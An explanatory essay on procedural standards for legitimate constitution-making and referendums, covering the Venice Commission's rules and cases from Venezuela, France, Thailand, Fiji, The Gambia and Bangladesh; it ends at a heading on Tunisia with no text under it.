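# Procedural standards for legitimate constitution-making and referendums

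## New constitutions and the bodies that judge how they are made

A constitution sets up a state's institutions, divides power among them and limits what they may do. Most do not last long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the life expectancy of national constitutions since 1789 at about 19 years. When a government announces a new constitution, judges have to decide which text to apply, officials whose orders to follow, and foreign governments whose signature commits the country. The old constitution often gives them no answer. Lawyers and political scientists therefore look at how the new one was made: who chose the drafters, whether the government's opponents took part, how large a majority the text needed, and whether voters could judge it freely. These standards are procedural, so a constitution can meet all of them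 and still contain bad provisions.

Abebe, Hickey and colleagues report in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, a survey of 2025, that the number of active constitutional reform processes worldwide rose that year, while safeguards tended to weaken. In Madagascar, a youth protest movement left a power vacuum that ended in military rule and the suspension of the constitution. Syria's new authorities quickly adopted a transitional constitution, but it remains unclear how the country will get a permanent one. In Chad, Djibouti, Guinea, El Salvador and Nicaragua, incumbents used constitutional reform to entrench themselves, including by evading term limits.

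### Amendment, replacement and constituent power

An amendment changes a constitution under that constitution's own rules, for example by a two-thirds vote in parliament. A constitutional replacement puts a new constitution in place of the old one, whether or not the old one provides for this. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a government with enough votes can rewrite most of a text and call the result an amendment. Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional change, calls a change that deep a "dismemberment". St-Hilaire, in *Richard Albert v. the Venice Commission*, reads the term as marking a choice about which changes are minor and faithful to the constitution, rather than a claim about the nature of constitutions.

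The classic account of why replacing a constitution is different comes from the Abbé Sieyès, a French clergyman who published the pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* in January 1789, a few months before the Revolution. Sieyès separated constituent power, the power to make a constitution, from the powers a constitution grants. A parliament or a court holds only granted powers, so it must act within the constitution that created it. Constituent power belongs to the nation, which exists before any constitution and which no earlier constitution can bind. A nation of millions cannot meet, so Sieyès thought it should appoint extraordinary representatives to make its constitution. The modern form of that idea is the constituent assembly, a body chosen to draft or adopt a constitution.

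This explains how a constitution could be valid without permission from its predecessor, but not how to recognise the nation's will. A general who has just seized power can claim to speak for the people as easily as an elected assembly can, and generals have often done so. Procedural standards are largely an attempt to distinguish between the two.

Some constitutions provide for their own replacement. Spain's allows total revision, which requires two-thirds majorities in two successive parliaments and then a referendum. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, but the article sets no procedure for adopting one. The United States Constitution has rules only for amendment.

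Amendment rules can also be impossible to follow. In Haiti, the amendment procedure depends on state institutions that have yet to be re-established. In its *Final Opinion on Possible Constitutional and Legislative Solutions*, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, accepted that any amendment before then would have to follow a procedure outside the constitution. It suggested approval by referendum to compensate for the loss of legality. Its advice to Ukraine was much stricter. Under its *Opinion on the Law on National Referendum*, even a wholly new constitution must follow the procedure in the constitution in force, including the qualified majority in parliament. The advice seems to differ because Ukraine had a working parliament and Haiti did not.

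Bangladesh is harder to classify. After an uprising in July 2024 drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from office, an interim government negotiated a package of reforms with the political parties, the July National Charter. Because Bangladeshi courts had annulled constitutional amendments passed by parliament, the commission that negotiated the charter proposed that the next parliament sit for 180 working days as a constitutional reform assembly, using constituent power instead of its ordinary power to amend. In February 2026 over 68 percent of voters approved the charter. In elections that month the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won more than two thirds of the seats with just under half of the vote. The party has reservations about key parts of the charter, including a second chamber with proportional representation, and Abebe and colleagues conclude that the reforms now depend on it. On Sieyès's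 view the voters ought to outrank the party. But the referendum asked whether the next government should pursue the reforms, so even a follower of Sieyès could doubt that the voters had yet made a constitution.

### Legality, legitimacy and effectiveness

People who argue about a new constitution often confuse three questions: whether it was made under the rules of the old one (legality), whether people have good reason to accept its authority (legitimacy), and whether courts, officials and most of the population actually follow it (effectiveness).

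An invented case shows how legality, legitimacy and effectiveness can differ. Varenia's constitution allows amendment by two thirds of parliament but has no procedure for replacing the constitution. After mass protests, the president flees. A caretaker government organises an election to a constituent assembly, and every large party competes. The assembly adopts a new constitution by a wide margin, and voters approve it. The new constitution is illegal under prior law because parliament never voted on it, but it has a strong claim to legitimacy. It is only partly effective, since judges in the capital apply it while the army garrison and the northern courts still follow the old one. If the president had instead stayed, jailed opposition leaders and pushed sweeping amendments through parliament with exactly two thirds of the votes, the changes would have had a poor claim to legitimacy. They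 would still have been legal, at least under the wording of the amendment rule, and probably effective throughout the country within weeks.

Courts have sometimes treated a new regime as lawful because it had taken effective control. In October 1958 President Iskander Mirza abrogated Pakistan's constitution and declared martial law. Within weeks the country's Supreme Court, drawing on the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, held in *State v. Dosso* that a successful revolution creates a valid new legal order. The same court rejected that reasoning in 1972, in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab*. The *Dosso* approach has the practical merit of never leaving a country without law, but it also rewards any coup that succeeds.

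A foreign ministry that has to deal with somebody tends to look first at who is in control, while a judge who swore an oath to the old constitution will probably start with legality. Procedural standards bear mainly on legitimacy, and they matter most where prior law doesn't cover the situation or where someone has followed it to the letter for a bad purpose.

The question of which constitution is valid now also arises for AI systems. Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent to process payments, and the developer built the agent to obey the law and defer to legitimate institutions. Two people who both claim to be the minister, each under a different constitution, send it conflicting orders. The agent cannot obey the law until it can tell which constitution is in force. AI recognition means that an AI system treats a constitution as the valid source of legal authority when it decides whose instructions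 and which laws count. People disagree about whether a system should do this by applying procedural standards or should leave the matter to human institutions.

### The Venice Commission

No treaty sets out the steps a country must follow to make a constitution. In Europe, the main source of standards is the Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law. De Visser (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Role of the Venice Commission*, traces it to Antonio La Pergola, an Italian minister who in the late 1980s proposed a body to promote respect for democracy and the rule of law. Eighteen Western European states founded it in 1990 under the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. They wanted to help countries leaving communism rebuild their constitutions. States outside Europe have been able to join as full members since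 2002.

The Venice Commission's *Mandate and Founding Documents* gives its current membership as 61, made up of the 46 Council of Europe states and 15 others. The United States, one of the 15, is leaving. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 7 January, orders withdrawal from the Commission and from International IDEA, the organisation behind the 2025 survey. The Commission recorded the announcement two days later, but its website has continued to list an American member, David Kaye, and its *Member states (61)* still counts the United States.

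The Council of Europe's *Resolution Res(2002)3* (2002) contains the Commission's statute. Each member state appoints one expert and one substitute for renewable four-year terms, and neither may take instructions from anyone. The Commission can study a general subject on its own initiative, but it gives an opinion on a particular country only on request. The request may come from the state itself, one of the Council of Europe's main bodies or its Secretary General, the European Union, or another participating international organisation. One state may also ask about another, but unless the two agree, the request goes to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. Because a flawed process may receive no opinion if nobody requests one, the lack of criticism from the Commission is weak evidence that a process was sound.

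The Venice Commission's opinions on particular countries repeat the same core requirements. Its 2017 opinion on constitutional changes in Türkiye named "transparency, openness and inclusiveness" among the key requirements of democratic constitution-making, along with enough time and suitable conditions for real debate of controversial issues. The Commission wanted political parties, civic associations, academics and the media to take part in that debate, and warned against rigid deadlines. Its guidance on referendums is much more detailed. The Council of Europe's *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) covers matters ranging from voter registers to campaign money. The Commission began revising the original code because it was worried by a series of referendums, most of which aimed to concentrate power and weaken parliamentary control.

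All of this is soft law, which courts and governments cite and take guidance from but which does not bind them as a treaty does. When the Committee of Ministers took up the original code in 2008, it only invited public authorities to be guided by it. A government that ignores an opinion may suffer politically, but the opinion alone imposes no legal penalty.

Governments nonetheless seek the Commission's advice. De Visser attributes this partly to its independence, which makes its involvement in a domestic process easier to accept than that of a foreign state or an international lender with its own interests. Its approval is also politically useful to them. In 1998 the committee drafting Albania's constitution sought the Commission's endorsement to lend the draft legitimacy and blunt attacks on it by a former president, Sali Berisha. This is a reason for some caution about the arrangement,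 since a government may want the Commission's approval more than its advice.

De Visser studied the Commission's work in Iceland, Tunisia, Belgium and Hungary and criticised its method as almost unlimited in its flexibility. She argued for firmer procedural rules and for more care in identifying the shared standards against which the Commission measures a draft. According to St-Hilaire, Richard Albert finds the Commission too formalist in opposing referendums that a constitution does not provide for. St-Hilaire points out that Albert himself wants lawmakers to follow clear written rules for constitutional change, which seems at odds with this objection.

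### Other sources, and the one binding text

ODIHR is the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body whose members include the United States, Canada and the states of Central Asia. It also reviews draft laws. Its observers can supply evidence about how a referendum was conducted, which a legal opinion on a draft cannot. ODIHR's *Opinion on the Provisions of the Draft Code*, written for Moldova, acknowledges that universal standards for constitutional revision are hard to define because amendment procedures often reflect a country's own history, and it turns to soft law for guidance.

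The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Stockholm. It compares constitutional processes and advises the people running them, but it does not act as a judge. Bangladesh's reform commission, for example, consulted parties and citizens about what was wrong, then used International IDEA's comparative work to look for remedies.

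Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty with more than 170 parties, is the one binding text behind the work of these bodies. It gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, "directly or through freely chosen representatives", and to vote in genuine periodic elections. The article does not mention constitution-making, but the UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who monitor the treaty, stated in its General Comment 25 of 1996 that citizens take part directly in public affairs when they choose or change their constitution. Courts and governments give weight to the Committee's interpretations, although these are not binding in the way the treaty is.

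In *Marshall v. Canada* (1991), the Committee had already limited what the right requires. Between 1983 and 1987, Canada's federal and provincial leaders held conferences on the constitutional rights of the country's aboriginal peoples. The federal government invited four national associations to represent those peoples but refused Mi'kmaq leaders a seat of their own. The Committee agreed with the Mi'kmaq leaders that the conferences counted as the conduct of public affairs, so Article 25 applied, but it found no violation. It reasoned that a group does not gain an unconditional right to choose how it takes part merely because a decision affects it directly. Each state's legal system determines the form of participation, provided it imposes no unreasonable restrictions.

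Writers on constitution-making often call for both public participation and inclusion, but *Marshall* leaves a large gap between the legal support for each. Public participation is the involvement of individual citizens through voting, consultation or submissions, and Article 25 gives it some support in binding law. Inclusion means that organised political and social groups, including opponents of the government, are among those who decide the text. After *Marshall*, a party or people that wants its own representatives in that group must rely mostly on national law, soft law, or evidence that inclusive processes have better outcomes. However, the Mi'kmaq were indirectly represented through the national associations, and the Committee did not have to consider a government that excludes all its opponents.

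## Whether a new constitution may bypass the old amendment rules

The Venice Commission's rule against bypassing the amendment procedure exists mainly to stop presidents who lack the required majority in parliament from using a referendum instead. A president whose party holds 55 percent of the seats cannot amend a constitution that requires two thirds, but might well win a referendum, which usually requires only a majority of those who vote.

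The Council of Europe's Revised Code contains the most exact statement of the rule. Guideline II.1 allows a referendum only where the constitution, or a statute that conforms to it, provides for one. Under the explanatory memorandum, even a sovereign people can decide only in accordance with the law, and a referendum to change the constitution may never serve as "an alternative mechanism to those provided in the law". Sieyès held the opposite view, that the people need not follow existing law.

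In its *Report on Constitutional Amendment* (2010), the Venice Commission had no general preference for or against referendums, and thought a country could legitimately include one in its amendment procedure or leave it out. It objected to executives using a referendum to bypass parliament, where an amendment normally needs a qualified majority. Its *Report on Term-Limits Part I* repeats the passage and calls this a "danger and potential temptation".

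The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Issues Raised by Decree No. 2878* (2017), which concerns Venezuela, endorsed "constitutional continuity", the principle that an entirely new constitution should follow the old one's amendment procedure "to the extent possible". That qualification leaves room for the Commission's more lenient advice to Haiti.

### What prompted the stricter code

Ukraine was an early example of the problem. KHPG's *Venice Commission*, a report by a human rights group in Kharkiv, recounts how parliament flagrantly broke its own rules of procedure when it passed a referendum law on 6 November 2012. Amending the constitution required 300 votes in parliament. The ruling Party of Regions had fewer, which many analysts thought was one reason for the law.

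The Commission started revising its 2007 code in October 2016, when it warned against using referendums to avoid safeguards such as a qualified majority in parliament. A few weeks earlier, Azerbaijan's president had put constitutional amendments to a referendum without a prior vote in parliament, and voters had approved them, lengthening the presidential term from five years to seven. Azerbaijan's constitution permits changes to its text only by referendum, so checking only whether the process was legal would not have revealed the problem. The Revised Code therefore also warns presidents and governments against using referendums to upset constitutional checks and balances.

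The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, wanted a stricter rule. In PACE's *Updating guidelines to ensure fair referendums in Council of Europe member States* (2019), the British MP Cheryl Gillan proposed that an executive should be unable to call a referendum on a constitutional proposal unless the legislature had already endorsed the referendum or passed the proposal. The Revised Code requires only that parliament have the chance to give a non-binding opinion when another authority puts a text to the vote. The Commission's advice to individual countries has sometimes been stricter than its code. In a joint opinion on Kyrgyzstan, the Venice Commission and ODIHR recalled their earlier warnings against holding constitutional referendums without first securing a qualified majority in parliament.

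### Philadelphia and Paris

The United States and France both adopted central parts of their constitutions in breach of the existing amendment rules. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, could be changed only if Congress and all 13 state legislatures agreed. Rhode Island had used its veto in 1782 to stop a federal import duty that almost every other state supported. In February 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia for the sole purpose of revising the Articles. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution, which would take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine states had approved it. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. The new government began work the following spring, before North Carolina and Rhode Island had ratified.

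James Madison defended bypassing the old amendment rules in *The Federalist* No. 40. He argued that one state should not be able to decide the fate of the other 12, and that popular approval would cure any defect in the delegates' authority. Women, enslaved people and many men without property could not vote, so the approval came from a small minority of adults.

The Philadelphia Convention would fail the Revised Code, but it differs from the cases that worry the Commission. No executive controlled the process. Congress forwarded the text to the states, each state that took part called its own convention, and opponents came close to winning in Massachusetts, Virginia and New York. The delegates also replaced an impossible threshold with one that was still high, at nine of 13 states, or more than two thirds.

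Charles de Gaulle's referendum of 1962 is much closer to the abuse the Commission has in mind. Article 89 of the French constitution requires both houses of parliament to pass an amendment in identical terms before voters or a joint session can approve it. De Gaulle wanted voters to elect the president directly, in place of an electoral college of about 80,000 mostly local officeholders, but the Senate was unlikely to agree. He used Article 11 instead, which lets the president put certain bills on the organisation of government to a referendum. The Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, told him this was unconstitutional, and the National Assembly voted his government out. De Gaulle dissolved the Assembly and held the referendum on 28 October, when about 62 percent voted yes.

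The president of the Senate asked the Constitutional Council to strike the law down. On 6 November the Council held that it had no jurisdiction. It reasoned that its task was to review laws passed by parliament, whereas a law that the people adopt by referendum directly expresses national sovereignty. Sieyès would have agreed, but the decision meant that a president could break the amendment rule without the Council striking down the result, as long as he won the vote.

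Direct election proved popular, and no later government has reversed it, but this is better evidence for the reform than for the method used to adopt it. De Gaulle tried Article 11 again in 1969, to reform the Senate and the regions, and resigned when he lost. To address the French problem, the Revised Code says that a court or other independent body should review a text's validity before the vote, when it does not yet have to overrule a majority. The Constitutional Council moved some way in this direction in 2000, when it began to accept certain challenges to decrees calling a referendum.

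### Venezuela's decree and Thailand's three referendums

By 2017 the opposition controlled Venezuela's National Assembly, and President Nicolás Maduro could use a constituent assembly to outrank it. He called one by decree on 1 May and set its electoral rules in another decree three weeks later. Venezuela's constitution provides for its own replacement. Article 347 places constituent power in the people, who may exercise it by calling a constituent assembly. Article 348 gives the president, among others, the "initiative" for calling one. Maduro took this to mean that he could convene the assembly himself, while his critics thought it let him ask voters whether to convene one, as Hugo Chávez had done in 1999.

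The Supreme Court's constitutional chamber sided with Maduro because no provision explicitly required a referendum. The Venice Commission thought this reasoning weak because the judges had not explained why the two articles use different words. Venezuela's constitution also requires a referendum even for minor amendments, so it would be odd if a complete replacement could begin without one. The Commission states at one point that the president should not be entitled to call an assembly without a referendum, but it formally concludes only that the question could not be considered "finally settled".

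Luis Almagro, head of the Organization of American States, had requested the opinion, and he described its conclusion as more definite than it is in the endorsed version. The Uruguayan news agency MercoPress (2017) reported his statement that, according to the Commission, only the Venezuelan people could convene the election, not the executive. Almagro was summarising the preliminary version, whereas the endorsed opinion does not clearly support either side on the central question of who could call the assembly.

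The Commission was much firmer about the electoral rules, holding that only the National Assembly could make them. Caracas, with about 1.9 million people, received seven seats, while the municipality of Maroa, with about 2,000, received one, so a vote in Maroa carried roughly 136 times the weight of one in Caracas. A further 181 of the 553 seats went to social and occupational groups such as students, workers and pensioners, whose members could cast a second vote.

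The Commission also accepted that a constituent assembly in Venezuela would not be subordinate to the existing constitution, although it would have to respect democratic values and human rights. The Commission therefore does not deny constituent power where a constitution provides for it. It objected that an officeholder with only granted powers had set the rules for how the people would exercise their constituent power.

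The opposition boycotted the election in July. The assembly dismissed the attorney general in its first days, took over legislative powers later in August, and dissolved at the end of 2020 without producing a constitution. So most of the damage came from what the assembly did to other institutions, which a referendum on a finished text could not have prevented.

In Thailand, judges have added steps to the written procedure. The 2017 constitution, which a military junta drafted, contains no clause on its own replacement. The Constitutional Court held in 2021 that parliament could begin a rewrite only after asking the voters. In September 2025 it required three referendums: one on whether to have a new constitution, one on the principles and method of drafting, and one on the finished text. Parliament may combine the first two. On 8 February 2026, 60.16 percent of valid votes were for a new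 constitution, 31.28 percent were against, and the rest were "no opinion". Turnout was 69.65 percent.

More than 21 million people voted yes, but the vote did not create a drafting body. Parliament still has to pass an amendment to create one, with the support of at least a third of senators. A bill from the Pheu Thai party had failed in October 2025 despite 561 votes in favour, because only 60 came from senators.

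It was also unclear who could write the text. The 2025 ruling appeared to forbid direct election of the drafting assembly. In June 2026, the Thai news site Prachatai (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had described informal talks with three of the court's judges. According to the committee, voters could elect the entire assembly without parliament having to approve the winners, but could not elect the smaller group that does the drafting. Informal remarks by three judges are a poor basis for a constitution, because people can follow a prescribed procedure only if they can find out what it is.

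Thailand seems to satisfy the rule against bypassing the old amendment procedure, but with a considerable drawback. The current constitution, which sets the rules for its own replacement, won 61.4 percent of the vote in a 2016 referendum, after the junta had banned criticism of the draft. To preserve legal continuity, reformers must therefore respect a text made under conditions that the Commission would not accept today.

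### Whether prior law can bind the people

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, held that the old amendment rules cannot bind a people making a new constitution. In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), he treated a constitution as a people's decision about the form of its political existence, and constituent power as the will behind that decision. No legal procedure could authorise or limit this power, and a people that had used it once could use it again. Schmitt even allowed a people to express its will by acclamation, in which a crowd shouts its approval or refusal. His account offers little help in distinguishing a people's decision from that of a leader who claims to speak for it.

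Joel Colón-Ríos, a constitutional theorist in New Zealand, accepts that the people may break an amendment rule, but only through a democratic process. In *Weak Constitutionalism* (2012) he argues that citizens must be able to remake their constitution through open and highly participatory means. They might collect signatures to force a vote on calling an elected constituent assembly, for example. In his view, a constitution that does not allow citizens to remake it in this way lacks democratic legitimacy, however good its contents. One imposed by officials or foreigners can gain legitimacy by allowing it. Maduro's decree would easily fail this test. Colón-Ríos and the Venice Commission disagree only where a constitution has no mechanism for citizens to remake it.

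Constitutions can draw legitimacy from sources other than legal continuity. Bagchi (2015), in *Exploring Constitutional Legitimacy*, makes this point about New Zealand, where lawyers usually justify the constitution by its unbroken descent from British law. That justification cannot work for newly independent states that base their constitutions on local authority rather than inherited law, or for governments that courts accepted after a revolution. These examples show that a country can recover from a break in legal continuity, but they give no way to judge in advance which breaks are worth the risk.

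Fiji's constitution shows how an amendment rule can make a constitution very hard to change. The government of Frank Bainimarama, who had taken power in a coup in 2006, brought it into force in 2013 without a referendum. An amendment needed the support of three quarters of all members of parliament and then three quarters of all registered voters. Turnout at the 2022 election was about 68 percent, so an amendment would have failed even if everyone who voted that year had supported it. In March 2025 a bill to loosen the rule won 40 of the 55 votes in parliament, two short of the number required.

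The cabinet then asked the Supreme Court for its opinion. On 29 August 2025 the court accepted the 2013 constitution as the law in force but lowered both thresholds, to two thirds of all members of parliament and a simple majority of those voting in the referendum. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the constitution's text, but it is a milder remedy than an unbound constituent assembly because it keeps a supermajority in parliament and a popular vote. The main danger is that it sets a precedent a government with friendly judges could use to lower a threshold that is merely inconvenient.

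The Gambia is weaker evidence for the same complaint. Its constitution dates from the rule of Yahya Jammeh, who seized power in 1994 and lost the 2016 election. Replacing it requires the support of three quarters of all members of the National Assembly, followed by a referendum in which at least half of registered voters take part and 75 percent of those voting say yes. In September 2020, a replacement bill failed because its 31 votes in favour, with 23 against, fell short of three quarters. A revised bill failed in July 2025 with 35 votes in favour and 21 against; it needed 44.

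Thirty-five is about 60 percent of the Assembly's 58 members, so both bills would also have failed under an ordinary two-thirds rule. The members also disagreed on substance. The 2020 draft would have counted President Adama Barrow's current term towards a limit of two, and critics of the later draft complained that it had removed checks on the president. Unlike Fiji, where a large majority faced an extreme rule, The Gambia never had a large majority, and bypassing its Assembly would have meant siding with one half of a divided country.

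### Legal continuity in stages

Andrew Arato, a political theorist at the New School, thinks a country need not choose between an amendment rule it cannot use and letting the people make a constitution without legal limits. His *Post Sovereign Constitution Making* (2016) describes a process that begins with the old regime and its opponents negotiating an interim constitution, often at a round table. The existing legislature enacts it under the old amendment rule, which preserves legality. A freely elected assembly then writes the permanent constitution within limits that the interim text sets and a court can enforce. South Africa followed this sequence in the 1990s.

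In this model, legitimacy comes from the negotiation and the later election, with very little from the old legislature, and no single body can claim to be the people. But the model depends on an old regime that is weak enough to negotiate and still able to deliver its parliament's votes. Haiti has no parliament that could pass an interim constitution, and Bangladesh's was dissolved within days of the prime minister fleeing.

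David Landau, an American scholar of comparative constitutional law, is concerned with what an assembly can do when nobody may restrain it. In *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* (2013), he argues that it is worse for one leader or party to write the rules alone than for the process to end in deadlock. He thinks the idea of an unbound constituent power makes this easier because it gives courts and legislatures a reason to stand aside. Landau compares Chávez's Venezuela with Bolivia between 2006 and 2009. Evo Morales's party had a majority in Bolivia's constituent assembly, but his opponents kept enough power in other institutions to force changes to the draft. Maduro's assembly in Venezuela, elected in 2017, closely fits Landau's warning.

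This is a good argument for keeping independent institutions in place while an assembly works, but a weaker one for obeying every old amendment rule to the letter. On Landau's reasoning, the most important safeguard is that somebody outside the dominant party can still refuse, and a rule like Fiji's requires much more than that.

### Strict legality and democratic restoration

The Venice Commission's stated worry is about executives, but its rule applies to everyone. In April 2008 Albania's two largest parties amended the constitution together, and opponents sought a referendum to repeal the changes. The Constitutional Court asked the Commission whether such a vote was admissible, and it said no. *A review upon the 'Amicus curiae brief of the Venice Commission'* (2009) accuses the Commission of neglecting general democratic principles and of being technically careless. The criticism has some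 force, since the demand did not come from a president trying to bypass parliament. Without that danger, the case against the referendum has to rest on legality and the stability of the constitution.

Poland has prompted a broader version of the complaint. Between 2015 and 2023 the governing Law and Justice party brought the country's constitutional court and judicial council under its influence, partly by unlawful appointments. The coalition that succeeded it lacks the two-thirds majority in the lower house that a constitutional amendment requires, and presidents allied with Law and Justice have been able to veto its statutes. *The Venice Commission and the Lawmaking Process in Constitutional Reconstruction* (2025) uses the Polish case to argue that the Commission's approach to lawmaking is largely formalistic and puts procedural legality ahead of the democratic substance a country needs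 to recover. The paper argues that the Commission should pay more attention to context.

The Commission's advice on Polish judges illustrates the disagreement. In the Commission's view, a government restoring the rule of law must also observe it. In October 2024 it recognised that the judicial council's loss of independence had tainted a large number of appointments. It still opposed a law that would undo them all at once, and asked for individual assessment, with similar cases grouped together.

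The Polish dispute concerns statutes and judicial appointments, so it applies to new constitutions only by analogy. The Commission has been more flexible than its critics suggest, as its advice to Haiti shows. But if it relaxed the rule for governments that promise to restore democracy, it would have to decide which of them to believe. Maduro's decree, for example, presented his assembly as a way to let the people express their views and to guarantee peace.

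## How the members of a constituent assembly are elected

The assembly that Maduro called in 2017 had grossly unequal constituencies, but an assembly can be one-sided for other reasons. In July 1999, less than six months into Hugo Chávez's presidency, Venezuelans elected the assembly that wrote the constitution Maduro later set out to replace. Chávez's candidates won about 95 percent of the seats with about 65 percent of the votes. A standard for constituent assemblies therefore has to cover how votes become seats and what kind of body voters are choosing, as well as whether the assembly is elected.

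### Who does the drafting

A country can elect an assembly solely to write a constitution, give the work to its ordinary legislature, appoint a commission, or choose citizens by lot. *Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, Gargarella and colleagues, 2018) holds that elected assemblies have made every modern constitution except the French one of 1958, leaving aside sham constitutions that put no real limits on the government. This seems too strong, since no elected assembly made Fiji's 2013 constitution. But appointed bodies more often prepare a text for an elected one than make the final decision themselves.

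An ordinary legislature is the easiest body to use as a constituent assembly. It already has a mandate from the voters, its parties are used to bargaining with each other, and using it avoids creating a rival body that might claim to outrank the courts. The main objection is that its members would be defining their own powers, and could be influenced by what Jon Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), called institutional interest. He expected a legislature that writes a constitution to favour parliament over the president and the judges, keep its existing number of chambers, and give itself wide powers of amendment.

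Elster, a political theorist at Columbia University, checked these predictions against Eastern Europe after 1989, where ordinary legislatures wrote all the new constitutions. Most of these constitutions created weak presidents. The one-chamber parliaments of Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria kept one chamber, and the two-chamber parliaments of Poland and Romania kept two. Only Romania required a referendum for amendments. But most of the constitutions also created strong constitutional courts, which self-interested parliaments would be expected to avoid. The Czech parliament also added a second chamber, apparently to offer seats to Czech members of the federal parliament in return for voting to dissolve Czechoslovakia.

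The pattern mostly fits, but no assembly in the region worked only on a constitution, so Elster had no such assembly to compare these legislatures with. A country with one chamber might have kept a single chamber no matter who wrote the constitution.

Elster recommends a specially convened assembly and would also deny legislatures a central role in ratification. His later chapter, *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, adds a practical reason for a special assembly. The Philadelphia Convention worked only on the constitution, while legislative and then executive business constantly interrupted the French assembly of 1789. The drawback, which worried Landau, is that a special assembly is the body most likely to push other institutions aside.

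A commission can be small, quick and expert, but nobody has voted for it, and whoever appoints its members can largely determine the result. Elster would keep the role of experts small even in an elected assembly. He thinks lawyers tend to resist the deliberately vague wording that parties sometimes need to agree.

Classical Athens chose its lawgivers by lot from the citizens who turned up on the day. A random sample can resemble the population more closely than most elected assemblies do, though less so if people can decline to take part. Selection by lot serves public participation but does little for inclusion, because parties and unions send no representatives and no member can commit an organisation to the result.

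### Upstream and downstream constraints

Whatever its type, a drafting body is seldom completely free to decide what goes into the constitution. Those who convene the assembly or select its members can set limits before it starts work, which Elster calls upstream constraints. Delaware's legislature, for example, instructed its delegates to Philadelphia to insist on an equal vote for every state. Downstream constraints come from those who must approve the finished text. Drafters who know that a king, a parliament or the voters can reject their work have to consider what those approvers will accept.

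The distinction is less clear in practice, because the people who convene an assembly usually also decide who must approve its text. Assemblies can also disobey the people who convene them, and Elster writes that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint." In West Germany in 1949, the occupying Allies wanted a decentralised state and a referendum on the constitution. The drafters resisted part of the first demand and persuaded the Allies to let the state legislatures, rather than the voters, ratify the text. They argued that a referendum would give the Communists an opening for propaganda.

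Limits set on a constituent assembly in advance are more likely to hold if an independent body can enforce them. In September 1996, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to certify the assembly's first text because parts of it did not comply with the principles in the interim constitution. The assembly amended the text, and the court accepted the new version. In 1999, Venezuela's Supreme Court set limits on that country's assembly but failed to defend them.

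### How 65 percent of the votes became 95 percent of the seats

Venezuela's 1961 constitution had no provision for a constituent assembly, and Chávez's alliance, the Patriotic Pole, had no majority in Congress. On 19 January 1999, two weeks before he took office, the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not need to amend the constitution before asking voters whether to convene an assembly. The court reasoned that the people had delegated power to their representatives but could still decide directly on matters for which the constitution made no provision (Maingon, Pérez Baralt and Sonntag, *La batalla por una nueva Constitución para Venezuela*, 2000).

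These authors read the judgment as keeping the process within the 1961 constitution. According to the American legal site Lawfare, Chávez took it to mean that constitutional limits could not bind the people's power to remake the government. Allan Brewer Carías (2007), in *Constitution Making process in defraudation to the Constitution*, groups Venezuela with Colombia in 1991 as a new type of case, in which judges opened the way to an assembly that the constitution did not regulate, without any prior break in the legal order. Brewer Carías is hardly neutral, since he was one of the few opponents of Chávez to win a seat.

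The government proposed the electoral rules, the electoral council amended them, and voters approved them in April by about 86 percent on a turnout of under 38 percent. The assembly had 131 seats: 104 for regional constituencies, 24 for a single national constituency, and three for indigenous peoples. Voters chose individual candidates and could mark as many names as their region had seats, plus up to ten for the national constituency. The candidates with the most votes won. The ballot showed names and photographs but no party symbols. Maingon and colleagues report that the aim was to keep party machines out and give independents a better chance.

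Rules like these can have the opposite effect. Suppose a region has five seats and 65 percent of its voters mark the same five names. No other candidate can get more than 35 percent, so the majority's candidates win all five seats.

Miriam Kornblith, in *Elecciones y referendos en Venezuela*, counts about 1,000 candidates opposed to Chávez, most of them competing with each other for the same voters. The Patriotic Pole, which supported him, ran a single list of 124 and handed out guides, called "kinos" after a lottery game, showing supporters which names to mark. The list covered every regional seat and 20 of the 24 national ones, and the opposition won the other four national seats.

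Caracas Chronicles' *The Long Journey of the 1999 Constitution* (2019) gives the opponents 22.1 percent of the votes and six seats, which leaves roughly 13 percent of the votes for candidates who apparently won no seats. The table compares the result with a proportional division of the 128 seats open to all candidates.

| | Share of votes | Seats won | Seats in proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
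| Chávez's candidates | 65% | 122 | 83 |
| Opponents | 22.1% | 6 | 28 |
| Other candidates | about 13% | 0 | 17 |
| Indigenous representatives | separate selection | 3 | 3 |

The three indigenous members also sided with Chávez, so a proportional division would have given him about 86 of the 131 seats instead of 125. He would still have had a comfortable majority, but one two seats short of two thirds, and 45 members from outside his alliance could have sat on committees and argued over the draft. These figures are rough because each voter could cast several votes, which makes the 65 percent a share of votes, not of voters, and because both sides would have campaigned differently under other rules.

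According to Kornblith, many of Chávez's opponents enthusiastically supported the electoral system, because civic groups had spent years campaigning against the closed party lists of the old one. The opponents then behaved as if the proportional rules that Venezuela had used since 1958 still applied. The election was therefore less of a trick than it can look from the totals, but this does not make the assembly more representative. Kornblith thinks the imbalance led people to see the constitution as one government's project, unlike the 1961 constitution, which rival parties had agreed on.

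The limits set on the assembly in advance did not last either. In April the Supreme Court had struck out a phrase describing the assembly as an original power. In August the assembly put the same idea into its own rules and declared every other state body subordinate to it. The court later accepted that the assembly's acts ranked above the 1961 constitution. In December, after voters had approved the new text but before its official publication, the assembly replaced the judges of the highest court, the attorney general and the electoral council.

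### Tunisia's proportional election

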